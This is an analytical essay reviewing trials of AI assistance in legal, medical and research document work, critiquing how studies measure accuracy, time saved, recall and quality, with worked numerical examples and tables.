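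Suppose participants in a trial average 90% accuracy with a standard deviation of 5 points, and 50 minutes with a standard deviation of 10. An unassisted reviewer who is 92% accurate in 58 minutes scores 0.4 − 0.8 = −0.4. An assisted reviewer who is 86% accurate in 38 minutes scores −0.8 + 1.2 = 0.4 and ranks higher. If the standard deviation for accuracy were 2.5 points instead, the unassisted reviewer would score 0 and the assisted one −0.4. The ranking would reverse even though neither reviewer's accuracy or time had changed.

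The number of minutes the score treats as equal to one error therefore depends on how much the participants vary, not on how much harm an error does. That can be acceptable in a laboratory, where psychologists want to measure whether ability changed, regardless of how cautious people chose to be. But an employer's results depend on how cautious people actually are.

*From Task Success to Productive Success* (Imai, İnan and Alikhani, 2026) uses a similar score for work with an AI assistant, subtracting standardised "interaction cost" from standardised quality. It estimates interaction cost from the amount of text the person writes and reads. Among conversations that produced travel plans with the same top quality rating, the longest had about 70 times the interaction cost of the shortest. Imai and colleagues repeated their analysis with different weights on quality and interaction cost and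 found that their main conclusions held, a check that any study using a combined score should make.

### What averages hide

These methods usually start from average accuracy, which counts every error equally. In the audit of default judgments by Worledge and colleagues, 4% of 188 granted cases had major defects that should have prevented a judgment, such as a debt that was too old. Errors in 10% of cases should have reduced the amount owed, and 32% had errors, mostly technical, that the debt buyer should have corrected before getting a judgment. A tool that removed many technical errors but let through a few more debts that were too old would raise average accuracy while making the outcomes less just.

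When defects are rare, accuracy can rise even as reviewers miss more of them. Suppose that 40 of 1,000 files have a major defect:

| | Defects found | Sound files wrongly flagged | Accuracy | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 30 | 30 | 96.0% | 75% | 50% |
| With AI | 20 | 5 | 97.5% | 50% | 80% |
| Approving every file | 0 | 0 | 96.0% | 0% | None flagged |

AI assistance increases accuracy by 1.5 points because reviewers raise fewer false alarms, but they also miss 20 defects instead of 10. If a missed defect costs $5,000 and a false alarm costs $50, using AI adds a net cost of almost $49 per file. If reviewer time costs $120 an hour, the tool would have to save 24 minutes per file to offset that cost, but the Los Angeles court's attorneys spend only about four minutes on each file.

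Few trials are large enough to measure recall on defects this rare. A random sample of 60 files would contain only two or three defective ones. Researchers can include extra defective files, but they must then recalculate precision for the real defect rate. If half the files in the trial were defective, the unassisted reviewers' precision would look like 96% instead of 50%. Their recall may also look too high, because people searching images tend to miss rare targets more often than common ones, and the same may be true of documents.

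Even if *n* independent drafts contain no serious errors, the true rate of serious errors could still be as high as about 3 / *n*, using the usual 95% confidence level. A hundred clean drafts are compatible with serious errors in 3% of drafts. In Lijo's example, checking stops being worthwhile once the error rate falls to 0.85%, and showing that a model is that reliable would take 352 drafts without an error.

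The spread of quality matters too. Suppose unassisted memos average 80 points with a standard deviation of 5, assisted memos average 82 with a standard deviation of 10, and both follow a bell curve. The assisted memos are better on average, but 4.5% of them fall below 65 points, compared with about 0.1% of the unassisted ones. That is a serious problem for an office that must never send out a memo below 65. A study can reveal this by reporting the share of work below a minimum standard as well as the average.

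An average can also combine people the tool helps with people it doesn't. In the study of customer service agents by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, which Lijo summarises, less-skilled agents resolved 30% more problems per hour with AI, and the quality of their work improved. The most skilled agents gained little or no speed, and the quality of their work fell slightly.

Most studies cannot show how often a tool helps, because each task is done only once, either with AI or without it. In METR's 2025 trial of software developers, AI made the work slower on average, but Lijo calculated that the data are compatible with AI having saved time on between 3% and 82% of the tasks.

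### How to read "40% faster with no loss of quality"

1. **What does 40% mean?** If people saved 40% of the time, they can do 67% more work per hour. If they worked 40% faster, they saved only 29% of the time.
2. **When did the clock stop?** The time should include checking and correction, along with any repairs by colleagues.
3. **Faster than whom?** Look for a randomly assigned group that did the same tasks at the same time with its normal tools.
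4. **Who judged the quality?** Graders should not know which work is assisted, and experts should settle the reference answers without seeing the AI's output.
5. **Does "no loss" mean "no significant difference"?** Find the confidence interval and look at its worse end. If the researchers claim non-inferiority, check that they fixed the margin in advance and explained why a loss of that size would be acceptable.
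6. **Could the study have detected a loss?** Very easy tasks, a poor answer key or a control group that secretly used AI can all make two groups look alike.
7. **What happened to the serious errors?** Look for recall on important defects and the share of work below a minimum standard, with separate results for experienced staff.
8. **What would an error have to cost for the tool to lose money?** Saving 40% of a one-hour task is worth $48 at $120 an hour. If accuracy might have fallen by 5 points, the tool is a safe purchase only where an error costs less than $960.

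## Finding and checking facts in long documents

The best evidence that an LLM can make document work both faster and more accurate comes from questions whose answers are stated somewhere in the document. A person can check the LLM's answer by reading the passage it came from, which usually takes less time than finding that passage.

### The default-judgment trial

Worledge and colleagues recruited 66 law students and gave them all an 80-minute training session, designed with one of the court's attorneys, on reviewing default judgments. Students with and without the tool then worked in separate rooms. Each student received 12 files and had up to ten minutes per file. Both groups used the same website and the same checklist of seven legal requirements, but only one group saw the tool's recommendations.

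The analysis compares 204 reviews from each group. If every student had finished 12 files, each group would have had 396 reviews. The paper does not explain the difference.

For each question, the tool retrieves the four or ten pages that seem most relevant. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 copies out the quotes and tables relevant to the requirement, and ordinary software searches the original file for each one. The tool discards any that the software can't find, and GPT-4.1 writes a recommendation from the rest. Students can therefore rely on a quote being in the file, although it may still be the wrong quote.

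| Requirement | Accuracy without AI | Accuracy with AI | Tool alone | Errors removed | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last payment date and time limit for suing | 78% | 88% | 87% | 47%* | 34%* |
| Balance when the lender wrote off the debt | 86% | 95% | 94% | 62%* | 30%* |
| Debtor's last known address | 85% | 92% | 89% | 48%* | 31%* |
| Every later owner of the debt | 88% | 93% | 92% | 44% | 18% |
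| Proof that the debtor agreed to the debt | 95% | 98% | 96% | 60% | 7% |
| Sworn declaration | 97% | 99% | 98% | 57% | 30%* |
| Request matches the original complaint | 90% | 91% | 93% | 5% | 24%* |

*Errors removed and time saved compare students with and without the tool. Asterisks mark statistically significant differences.*

All three significant gains in accuracy are on requirements that involve searching many pages. To check the last payment, for example, a student must find the date in the complaint, then look for evidence of it in the sworn declarations and their attachments. The tool shows the relevant passages together. Students also saved 30% of their time on the sworn declaration, but they were already 97% accurate on it without help.

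Proof that the debtor agreed to the debt is usually in one predictable place, so there was little search time to save. Tracing the owners of a debt takes more reasoning once the reviewer has found the documents, and quotes don't replace that reasoning. A tool that halves the time needed to find a passage, but not the time needed to judge it, would save 40% of the total if finding takes 40 seconds and judging takes 10, but only 10% if those times are reversed.

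### Missed defects and false alarms

Most files met most of the requirements, so the students' errors were usually false alarms. There were few real defects, and two of the seven requirements had none.

| Requirement | Defects | Found without AI | Found with AI | Precision without AI | Precision with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last payment date and time limit | 32 | 29 (91%) | 31 (97%) | 41% | 57% |
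| Debtor's address | 19 | 13 (68%) | 12 (63%) | 34% | 57% |
| Request matches complaint | 18 | 11 (61%) | 17 (94%) | 46% | 49% |
| Balance | 14 | 11 (79%) | 12 (86%) | 30% | 57% |
| Owners of the debt | 6 | 3 (50%) | 3 (50%) | 12% | 21% |

*Percentages in brackets are recall. The numbers of defects found are calculated from the published rates.*

The published rates imply that students without the tool made 167 errors in 1,428 answers (145 false alarms and 22 missed defects), while students with the tool made 91 errors (77 false alarms and 14 missed defects). False alarms therefore made up 68 of the 76 errors that the tool removed.

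Six of the eight extra defects that assisted students found concerned a single requirement, that the request match the complaint. Students found 11 of the 18 defects of this kind (61%) without the tool and 17 (94%) with it, a larger change than the one or two cases that Worledge and colleagues describe. Assisted students also raised about five more false alarms on this requirement, which cancelled most of the benefit. Only 11 defects were serious enough to prevent a judgment altogether, such as a debt that is too old. Students found eight of these without the tool and nine with it.

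The Los Angeles court has the opposite problem: it approves requests it should reject. In a random sample of 92 requests, it had rejected none for failing the requirements in the audit, although six had defects that should have prevented a judgment. The unassisted students were far more suspicious than the court, and the tool helped mostly by helping them recognize files without defects. The trial is therefore weak evidence of how many more bad claims the tool would catch in an office that approves almost everything.

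### The students, the tool and the two together

Average accuracy across the seven requirements was 88.3% for unassisted students, 92.6% for the tool alone, and 93.6% for assisted students. The assisted students did better than the tool on six requirements, but only by one to three percentage points, and the researchers did not show that this difference was statistically significant. The tool alone did better on the seventh requirement, which was whether the request matched the complaint.

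Most of the gain in accuracy therefore came from the tool's own answers. The students added about one point and spent about 37 seconds on each requirement. These figures are only weak evidence that people and the tool correct each other's mistakes, though a court may need a person to make the decision regardless of accuracy.

To look for over-reliance, the researchers compared how often each group correctly answered the questions that the tool got wrong. The unassisted students tended to do slightly better, so the tool probably misled some students who would have been right without it. The differences were only a few cases per requirement, and correct recommendations helped students more often than wrong ones hurt them.

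Students also made errors when the tool was right. The published accuracy figures imply that the tool gave 106 wrong recommendations, and the assisted students caught more than half of them. If they had accepted every correct recommendation, they would have made at most 52 errors, but they made 91. So in at least 39 cases, a student either rejected a correct recommendation or ran out of time. Running out of time could cause an error because the website counted unanswered requirements as met.

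The trial has several other weaknesses:

- **Answer key.** Annotators often disagreed about which files were defective, with kappas from 0.50 to 0.77 on the five requirements that had defects. The tool and the annotators also followed the same breakdown of each requirement into smaller questions, so the tool could share a misreading with the key.
- **Statistics.** Each student reviewed several files, and the paper describes no adjustment for this. The overall gains would probably remain significant, but the results for single requirements are less secure.
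- **Pace.** At 37 seconds each, seven requirements take over four minutes. Even the assisted students were therefore slower than the court's attorneys, who check more requirements in about that time.
- **Experience.** The students were new to the task and used the tool in a single session. The researchers plan a year-long study at the court.

### Searching patients' records

Gao and colleagues tested a similar tool, Scout, on medical records at Duke Health in North Carolina. Scout answers questions about a patient and links each claim to the note or test result it came from. Twenty doctors, nurses and other staff from seven specialties each completed a task for ten patients, such as preparing a case for a meeting of cancer specialists. Each person did five cases with Scout and five with the record system alone, starting with one or the other at random.

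Average time fell by 37.6% (95% confidence interval from 31% to 44%), from 9.67 minutes to 6.03. The 6.03 minutes include writing prompts and waiting for answers. The researchers told participants to verify their work. A test found no sign of carry-over.

A senior doctor in each specialty then scored the results from 0 to 10 without knowing which came from Scout. The researchers had already set a non-inferiority margin of half a point.

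| Score | Difference with Scout | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | +0.20 | −0.20 to +0.61 |
| Completeness | +0.84 | +0.44 to +1.24 |
| Relevance | +0.05 | −0.33 to +0.43 |

All three intervals lie above −0.5, so Scout passed. The researchers chose this margin because it is half the distance between neighbouring grades. But an accuracy score of 8 means no clinically significant errors, while a 7 means an error of moderate clinical relevance. An average loss of half a point could therefore mean that half of the documents fell from an 8 to a 7, which many hospitals would not accept. The worst plausible value for accuracy, −0.20, is better than the margin required and would correspond to one document in five falling by a grade.

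The evidence on quality depends heavily on individual graders. Each specialty had only one grader, who had also chosen the patients and written the task, and most specialties had only two participants. The evidence for the time saving is more reliable because it doesn't depend on anyone's judgement of quality.

Participants found the work less demanding with Scout, and their average score on a standard workload questionnaire fell from 33 to 24 out of 100. They thought they had performed slightly worse with it, although the graders found no decline. Gao and colleagues suggest that people feel surer of facts they found themselves.

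### Citations as a checking aid

Both tools give the user a passage to check, but a real passage can still be misleading. The Duke researchers checked all 187 claims that Scout made about five patients and found six without proper support. Two of those were true but lacked a citation. The others included outdated information that a newer note contradicted. A user who opened only the older note would have found support for the outdated claim.

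Citations are also much better at showing that a fact is present than that it is absent. If the court's tool reports that no sworn evidence supports the debtor's address, no quote can prove that the evidence is missing, so the reviewer must search the file or trust the tool.

Pointing readers to relevant passages seems to help them more than summarising the document. Worledge and colleagues describe an experiment in which Nielsen and colleagues (2024) gave 206 law students AI help with reading legal complaints. Highlighting the important passages cut the time by 30% with no measured loss of quality. Summaries alone did not save time or improve the work. One likely reason is that highlights take readers straight to the original words, whereas readers who don't trust a summary still have to find them.

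The benefit depends on people opening the sources. In *Is That Clear?* (2026), participants judging an LLM's responses opened a source for only 46% of them. When the LLM had first asked clarifying questions, they opened a source for 37% and spent an average of 55 seconds reviewing each response instead of 81. Perhaps the questions made them more confident that the response was right.

Interface design can change how much people read. *Attribution Gradients* (2025) compared a chat tool for asking questions about research papers with an interface that lets readers unfold each citation step by step. Participants opened a median of two papers with the chat tool, fewer than with the other interface, and some treated the chat as a substitute for reading.

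Requiring people to check sources does not completely prevent overreliance on an LLM. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), physicians answered 16 questions alone and then saw an LLM's answers with the relevant sentences in its sources highlighted. They had to judge whether each source supported the answer before giving their final answer. Their accuracy rose, but they also relied on the LLM when they should not have. A source can support a wrong answer, especially if it is outdated or leaves something out. The design also cannot separate the LLM's effect from any benefit of thinking about each question a second time.

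### Questions about a whole report

*Assessing Generative AI Value in a Public Sector Context* (Fitzpatrick, Kelly and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial with 143 staff at the Central Bank of Ireland that tested document reading and data analysis separately. Staff chose to answer questions about either an insurer's published report on its finances and risks or a large insurance dataset. They took a short test without AI, and the researchers then randomly assigned them to work with or without a tool based on GPT-4o.

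| Task | Score without AI | Score with AI | Time without AI | Time with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | 1.89 out of 4 | 2.21 out of 4 | 50 minutes | 33 minutes |
| Data | 36.5 out of 40 | 32.3 out of 40 | 32.5 minutes | 33.5 minutes |

Staff with AI took 34% less time on the document task and scored 17% higher. On the data task, they saved no time and scored 12% lower. Many data professionals had chosen the data task, and those without AI had a spreadsheet that already contained summary tables. The data comparison is still fair because the researchers randomised within each task, but it shows how AI affected people who were already good at the work and had suitable software.

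Part of the assisted group's higher score on documents came from the wording of the questions. Two questions could be answered "yes" or "no", and 35% of the unassisted group's answers to one and 25% to the other were some version of that. Such answers earned at most 1 point out of 4. Fewer than 5% of the assisted group's answers were so short, because the tool usually supplied more detail. Questions that explicitly asked for evidence might have produced a smaller difference. Adjusting for people's backgrounds and their results on the first test reduced the gain from 0.32 points to 0.23.

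The times are less reliable than those from the court study. Participants reported their own times, the researchers could not enforce the 60-minute limit, and about a quarter of the participants dropped out. Some who used AI said they had spent time exploring the tool, so regular users might save more time.

The group with AI did well when the answer was in one section of the report and worse when a good answer had to combine information from throughout it. In the court trial, the tool helped most with facts that took a long search, but it divided each requirement into narrow questions that a few quotes could settle. No single passage settles a broad question, such as how well a company has performed recently. A reader can check every quote in the answer to a broad question and still not know whether the tool left out something important.

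### Extracting data from research papers

A systematic review brings together all the studies on a question. Researchers writing one have to copy the number of patients, the treatments, the results and other facts from every study into a table. Like the court's checklist, this work involves answering many narrow questions about each document.

*Artificial intelligence-assisted data extraction with a large language model* (Gartlehner, Kugley and colleagues, 2025) tested AI assistance within six ongoing systematic reviews. One group of researchers checked data extracted by versions of Anthropic's Claude, and another extracted data without AI. The comparison covered 9,341 pieces of data from 63 studies, and the people judging the answers did not know which method had produced them.

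| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 91.0% | 89.0% |
| Major errors | 2.5% | 2.7% |
| Share of the required data found | 89.4% | 86.5% |

AI assistance also saved a median of 41 minutes per study, although the researchers had trouble tracking time consistently. Missing data was the most common error with both methods. People can miss data when checking as well as when searching, because someone who verifies what the LLM extracted may not notice what it left out.

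The 2-point gain in accuracy is less certain than it appears from the large number of answers. The 95% confidence interval for assisted accuracy, 90.4% to 91.6%, is about as narrow as it would be if all 9,341 answers were independent. But each study supplied about 148 answers, and one confusing paper can cause many errors. Even an intraclass correlation of 0.02 within studies would make the interval about twice as wide. The conclusions also became more cautious before publication. An earlier version, *AI-Assisted Data Extraction with a Large Language Model*, concluded that an LLM can improve accuracy, while the published version calls AI assistance a potentially viable and more efficient alternative.

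The two methods agreed on 77.2% of the data. If one is right 91% of the time and the other 89%, both must be right at least 80% of the time. Some pairs of answers must therefore have been counted as different even though both were acceptable, perhaps because they gave different amounts of detail. Gartlehner and colleagues acknowledge that classifying agreement and errors required subjective judgement.

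A smaller experiment supports the idea that AI saves most time when the facts are hard to find. Wang, Cao and colleagues (2025) trained a small LLM called LEADS on published reviews in *A foundation model for human-AI collaboration in medical literature mining*. Two medical researchers each used it for half of their 360 extraction tasks. Their accuracy was 85% with it and 80% without, and the average time fell from 113.9 seconds to 83.3, a saving of 26.9%. The saving was smallest for basic facts about a study, which are often in the abstract, and much larger for trial results, which are usually deep in the paper. With only two participants, these figures are weak evidence of how other researchers would perform.

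The same team tested LEADS on choosing which studies to include in a review. Fifteen clinicians each worked on ten topics, picking 10 studies from 30 candidates per topic. With LEADS, they found 81% of the studies that the published reviews had included, compared with 78% without it. The researchers report a time saving of 20.8%, although their average times of 580 seconds without LEADS and 449 seconds with it imply 22.6%. Real searches can produce thousands of candidates, so a trial with 30 may understate how much time a good ranking saves.

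### How much of the time is checking

Checking time limits the saving in data extraction too. *Evaluating the Performance of Claude 3.7 Sonnet in Data Extraction Automation* reports an average of 4.5 minutes per article for the LLM alone and 64.5 minutes with human verification, compared with about 240 minutes for people working without AI. Extraction with verification was therefore 73% faster than working without AI, but verification took 60 of the 64.5 minutes.

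*Evaluating a Customized Version of ChatGPT for Systematic Review Data Extraction* found a similar pattern with shorter tasks. The LLM took 26.6 seconds per study, and human review brought the total to just under 14 minutes, which was 22 minutes (about 61%) less than extraction by people alone.

Skipping the check would be risky because accuracy varies widely. Claude 3.7 Sonnet found 96.6% of the required data, and 98.2% of what it extracted was correct. But *Evaluating AI Performance in Systematic Literature Reviews for HEOR*, a case study in health economics, found that AI-assisted extraction was only 73% accurate on average, and a quarter of the cost data was wrong. *Human versus artificial intelligence for data extraction in systematic literature reviews*, which reviewed studies published since January 2025, found that AI was about as accurate as people overall. In some tasks with regulatory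 documents and clinical trials, however, accuracy ranged from 37% to 67%. An office should therefore measure a tool's accuracy on its own documents, separately for each type of fact, before deciding how much to check.

### A complete evidence review

Finding and extracting facts are only parts of a larger job, and time saved on them can be lost later. *AI-Assisted vs human-only evidence review* (Egan, Leak-Smith and colleagues, 2025) compared two complete reviews for the UK government. In early 2024, two similarly experienced junior researchers at the Behavioural Insights Team, a research company, separately reviewed the evidence on how the spread of new technology affects productivity. One worked without AI, and the other used ChatGPT, Claude and two AI search tools.

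| Stage | Hours without AI | Hours with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Searching for studies | 23 | 16 |
| Selecting studies | 10 | 14 |
| Analysing them | 34 | 15 |
| Writing the synthesis | 32.5 | 18.5 |
| Revising the draft | 18.25 | 27 |
| Total | 117.75 | 90.5 |

The researcher with AI finished a first draft in 36% less time. But the government departments that commissioned the work thought this draft was weaker, and it needed almost nine more hours of revision. The finished review took 23% less time. Selecting studies also took longer with AI, perhaps because the researcher without AI had already opened and skimmed many of the papers while searching.

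The two reviews were of similar quality and reached broadly similar conclusions, but only 4 of the 38 studies they cited appeared in both. The AI search tools rank papers differently from Google Scholar, which the researcher without AI used, and the two people may also have judged relevance differently. With only one researcher in each condition, the effect of AI cannot be separated from differences between the two people. A second researcher working without AI would have shown how much two reviews of the same question overlap when neither uses AI.

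## Drafting: legal memos, patent texts and clinical notes

A legal memo may leave out an issue or misread a precedent, and a patent application may protect less than the client needs. Unlike a wrong date, these errors can't be found by checking a single source page. Such documents rarely have an answer key, so trials of AI-assisted drafting rely on blinded quality scores.

In the best-known early trial, Noy and Zhang (2023) recruited 453 consultants, managers, grant writers and other professionals online and asked each to write two short, simple texts, such as a press release or an email. Half of them could use ChatGPT for the second text. *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz, 2024) summarises the trial as finding that people with ChatGPT finished faster and scored higher. Those who had written a poor first text gained in both speed and quality, while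 those who had written a good one gained only speed. Because most participants handed in ChatGPT's text almost unchanged, the quality gain largely reflects how well the model wrote such texts by itself.

### Four legal tasks with GPT-4

Choi and colleagues wanted to test longer and more realistic work. In the summer of 2023, 59 law students at the University of Minnesota each completed four assignments, which took almost eight hours on average. They first watched about two hours of training videos on using GPT-4. One group used it to draft a complaint (the document that starts a lawsuit) and a contract, and the other used it for a section of an employee handbook and a memo to a client.

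Students recorded their own times. The researchers paid them a flat fee and told them to work as if for a client who wanted a low bill, so they had no reason to work slowly. For each task, one of the researchers graded all the work without knowing who had used GPT-4.

| Task | Grade without AI | Grade with AI | Difference (95% confidence interval) | Minutes without AI | Minutes with AI | Time saved |
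|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complaint | 3.14 | 3.31 | +0.17 (−0.03 to +0.37) | 161 | 122 | 24% |
| Contract | 3.00 | 3.24 | +0.24 (+0.07 to +0.41) | 70 | 48 | 32% |
| Handbook section | 3.20 | 3.26 | +0.07 (−0.07 to +0.21) | 37 | 29 | 21% |
| Client memo | 2.92 | 2.85 | −0.07 (−0.34 to +0.18) | 244 | 216 | 12% |

*Grades are on a 4-point scale, where a B is 3.0 and a B+ about 3.3.*

All four time savings are statistically significant, but quality improved significantly only on the contract. Across the four tasks, GPT-4 saved about 97 of 512 minutes, or 19%. This is less than the savings on most of the individual tasks because the memo, where GPT-4 helped least, took almost half of the time.

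Choi and colleagues conclude that AI can speed up legal work without making it worse, but for the memo, the data are too imprecise to show that. The confidence interval includes a loss of 0.34 points, the difference between a B+ and a B.

The differences between tasks are also less certain than they look, because the same students used GPT-4 on both tasks where it seemed to improve quality. If this group was naturally stronger than the other by 0.1 grade points, and GPT-4 raised grades by 0.1 on every task, the measured gains would be 0.2 on the complaint and the contract and zero on the handbook and the memo, close to what the researchers found. They checked that the groups had similar earlier grades and graduation years, but with about 30 students in each, a difference of 0.1 could easily arise by chance. Rotating the tasks between more groups would have avoided this problem.

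On the assignments where GPT-4 raised grades, it raised the weakest students' grades most. A student who had scored one point higher on another assignment could expect to score 0.66 points higher on the complaint without GPT-4, but only 0.16 points higher with it. The pattern was similar for the contract. Fast and slow students saved roughly the same amount of time.

### Six legal tasks with newer tools

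In late 2024, Schwarcz and colleagues had 127 law students from Minnesota and Michigan rotate between two newer AI tools and working without AI. One tool, OpenAI's o1-preview, is a reasoning model, which works through a problem before it answers. The other, Vincent AI from the legal research company vLex, searches legal sources and bases its answers on what it finds (retrieval-augmented generation), and also supplies ready-made prompts. The researchers graded the work for accuracy, analysis, organisation, clarity and professionalism, according to Michigan Law Quadrangle (2025).

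LawNext's *another new study of legal ai shows some models can significantly improve* (2025) gives the results from the preprint, the version that the researchers released before publication:

| | o1-preview | Vincent AI |
|---|---|---|
| Quality gain on the four tasks that improved | 10% to 28% | 8% to 15% |
| Time saved on five of the six tasks | 12% to 28% | 14% to 37% |
| Hallucinations, such as invented cases or facts | 11 | 3 |

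The gains in quality were mainly in clarity, organisation and professionalism, though o1-preview also improved the legal analysis on three tasks. The evidence on accuracy was mixed for both tools, except that o1-preview made students more accurate when they analysed a single complaint supplied by the researchers. As in the fact-finding trials, AI improved accuracy when the student already had a document containing all the relevant facts.

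Neither tool improved work on the one transactional task, drafting a non-disclosure agreement, but in the earlier trial GPT-4 raised grades most on the contract task. Two contract tasks are too few to show whether AI helps with contracts in general, and the result may depend on how much of the wording the assignment supplies.

Schwarcz and colleagues contrast their quality gains with the small gains found in an earlier trial of GPT-4. Better models may explain the difference, but the two trials also used different assignments and grading. The later trial had no GPT-4 group, so the contribution of the newer models remains unclear. Percentages may also exaggerate the contrast. The GPT-4 gain on the contract was 0.24 points on a grade of 3.00, or 8%, the same as the smallest significant gain with Vincent AI.

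Each tool was available for about 254 assignments (two per student), so there were roughly four hallucinations per 100 assignments with o1-preview and one per 100 with Vincent AI. If both tools led to hallucinations equally often, a split at least as uneven as 11 to 3 would happen about 6% of the time. This is some evidence, though not conclusive, that Vincent AI, which searches legal sources, leads to fewer hallucinations.

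vLex's *Ready for Primetime* (2025), a press release, advertises that Vincent AI produced even fewer hallucinations than students working without AI. Schwarcz and colleagues describe the two numbers as roughly the same. With only three hallucinations to compare, their description is the safer one. The companies that make the two tools provided them free but did not fund the trial.

### Why the productivity figures changed

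The preprint also reported that productivity rose by 34% to 140% with o1-preview and by 38% to 115% with Vincent AI. The measure was quality points per minute, but the largest of these figures are too high to follow from the average gains in quality and time. Suppose that o1-preview's largest quality gain (28%) and its largest time saving (28%) both came on the same task. Dividing average quality by average time would then give a rise of

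1.28 / 0.72 − 1 = 78%.

The same calculation for Vincent AI gives at most 83%.

One possible explanation is that the researchers averaged the students' individual ratios, which lets a few people who rush inflate the result.

A revised version from 2025 gives the range as 50% to 130% in five of the six tasks, as does the article published in 2026. Combining the two tools' original ranges would have given 34% to 140%, so the researchers must have changed either the estimates or the rule for which ones to report. The abstracts don't explain the change. Until the calculation is clear, an office planning its staffing should rely on the time savings of 12% to 37%, which correspond to 14% to 59% more assignments per hour.

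### Three months with patent attorneys

Studies of law students using a tool for a few hours can't show what happens when lawyers use one every day. David Autor, an economist at MIT, and six Google researchers studied the effects of daily use in *Does AI Assistance Enhance or Erode Expertise?* (2026). They chose patent drafting because the exact wording of a patent's claims determines what the patent protects, and because lawyers need years of practice to write claims well.

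The Korean summary *Google과 NBER이 공개한 특허변호사 133명과 AI의 협업 실험 결과* (Park, 2026) describes a trial with 133 patent lawyers at eleven US law firms that draft patents for Google. Within each firm and level of experience, the researchers randomly chose which lawyers would get InFlow, an unreleased Google writing tool. The 90 lawyers who got it could use it to rewrite passages, insert new ones, comment on a draft and look for inconsistencies. The other 43 kept their usual legal software and got InFlow only after the trial.

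The lawyers drafted part of a patent from a fictional inventor's notes and drawings after about 10 days and again after about 90. Only the lawyers with InFlow could use AI for the drafting. The second time, everyone also had to review and correct a faulty draft without AI. Two of six attorneys from a separate firm graded each submission without knowing who had written it. They scored enforceability, technical accuracy, completeness, clarity and "strategic ambiguity", which means wording a claim broadly enough to be useful while staying within the rules.

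| Task | Lawyers without InFlow | Lawyers with InFlow | Effect of access on quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting, 10 days | 35 | 70 | +0.34 standard deviations |
| Drafting, 90 days | 31 | 67 | +0.38 |
| Reviewing without AI, 90 days | 29 | 62 | +0.32 |

*The overall effect on reviewing comes from The Signal's *Human Advancement* (2026).*

AI improved the drafts, and it helped lawyers with less than seven years' experience most. The researchers describe a gain of 0.34 standard deviations as a rise of about 10 percentile points. However, the quality scores in this trial were noisy. Two graders' scores for the same work correlated at only 0.47 to 0.59, so their average has a reliability of about 0.64 to 0.74 by the Spearman-Brown formula.

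The slightly larger effect after 90 days is weak evidence that lawyers got better at using the tool, because the second drafting task was harder, some lawyers had dropped out, and Google had updated InFlow several times, including switching its main chat model to Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The headline results concern quality, not speed. The trial's registration, *AI & Expertise research with patent lawyers* (Autor, 2025), listed time on each task as a main outcome, but the lawyers were to report it themselves. They also earned their usual hourly rate for the tasks, so they had little reason to finish early. To find out whether InFlow saves time, a law firm would need a trial that records time automatically and pays a fixed fee.

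### What the lawyers could do without AI

The review task tested whether lawyers who had worked with AI had also become better at judging drafts on their own. The draft they reviewed contained many errors of substance and style. For example, patent lawyers look for words such as "must" and "essential", which can unnecessarily narrow a patent's protection.

Senior lawyers (at least seven years' experience) who had had InFlow for three months scored 0.45 standard deviations higher than those without it. Access made no difference to junior lawyers' average score, but Google Research's *Does better work always mean better workers?* reports more strong scores and more weak ones among juniors with access. In *The economist behind the ‘China shock’ says AI is a paradoxical ‘skill-disequalizer’*, Autor told Lichtenberg (2026) that AI was "a performance equalizer, but a skill-disequalizer".

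His explanation is that lawyers need a basic understanding of the work before they can learn from an AI assistant. A senior lawyer who rejects a suggested claim may think harder about why it is wrong, but a junior who cannot see the problem learns nothing from it and may get less practice at writing claims.

The explanation is plausible, but the trial provides very little evidence about juniors. Only 24 juniors completed the review, and 7 of them had worked without InFlow. If scores vary about equally in both groups, the 95% confidence interval for the effect on juniors extends roughly 0.9 standard deviations either way. The trial can't rule out that juniors gained as much as seniors did, or lost as much as seniors gained. The apparent difference between juniors and seniors is also uncertain because seven people are too few to show how much unassisted juniors' scores normally vary.

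The same rough calculation for the 67 seniors gives an interval of about 0.5 either way. Adjusting for firm and experience may narrow it, but the seniors' gain also needs confirmation.

The seniors' higher scores may have another explanation. AI had generated the faulty draft, and lawyers who had spent three months correcting an AI tool's writing may have learned its typical mistakes. That skill is useful in an office that uses AI, but it differs from better judgment of patents in general. Having the lawyers review a faulty draft written by a person would help to distinguish the two.

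About a third of the lawyers did not complete the review (31% with InFlow and 33% without). The similar rates are reassuring, but the lawyers who dropped out could still have differed between the groups. Google supplied the tool, paid the direct costs and employed everyone on the research team except Autor.

A newer trial by Schwarcz and others had a more hopeful result for beginners. Midwest Frontier AI says that students did four legal tasks in sequence, some using Gemini 2.5 Pro from the start and others only for a final edit. The American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?* reports that those who used AI early also did better later, after the researchers took it away. But early use may have helped these students understand that particular problem, which then helped them in the next steps. The patent trial was a harder test of learning because it tested whether months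 of AI use improved lawyers' work on a new document.

### Emergency discharge notes

Doctors write many short documents from information they have just gathered, so saving even a little time on each note can matter. JUCM's *LLMs Save Time For ED Discharge Notes* summarises a study at a 2,400-bed hospital in South Korea. Six emergency physicians wrote discharge notes for 50 patient cases, producing 300 notes by hand and 300 by editing an LLM's drafts. Graders scored these notes and the unedited drafts from 1 to 5.

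| | Written by hand | LLM draft edited by a physician | Unedited LLM draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.03 | 4.23 | 4.34 |
| Correctness | 4.20 | 4.38 | 4.45 |

The median time fell 54%, from 69.5 seconds to 32.0. A physician who discharges 20 patients in a shift would save about 12 minutes at 37.5 seconds per patient. Assisted notes also scored higher than handwritten ones for conciseness (4.23 against 4.11) and clinical usefulness (4.17 against 3.85).

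Physicians' editing lowered the average score. The unedited drafts were 0.31 points more complete than the handwritten notes, and editing removed about a third of that advantage and more than a quarter of the advantage in correctness. Physicians may have introduced mistakes, or deleted details that the graders wanted but a colleague would not need.

The hospital may still need physicians to edit the drafts before sending them, because drafts with an average correctness of 4.45 could include a few dangerous errors. Removing one wrong drug dose may matter more than many small losses of detail. Researchers would need to count serious errors before and after editing to show whether the physicians' 32 seconds were worthwhile.

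Judging by the number of notes, each physician seems to have written up all 50 cases both ways. The second note on a case would take less time whichever method came second, because the physician already knew the case. So the comparison of times is reliable only if the researchers varied the order or left a long enough gap between the two notes.
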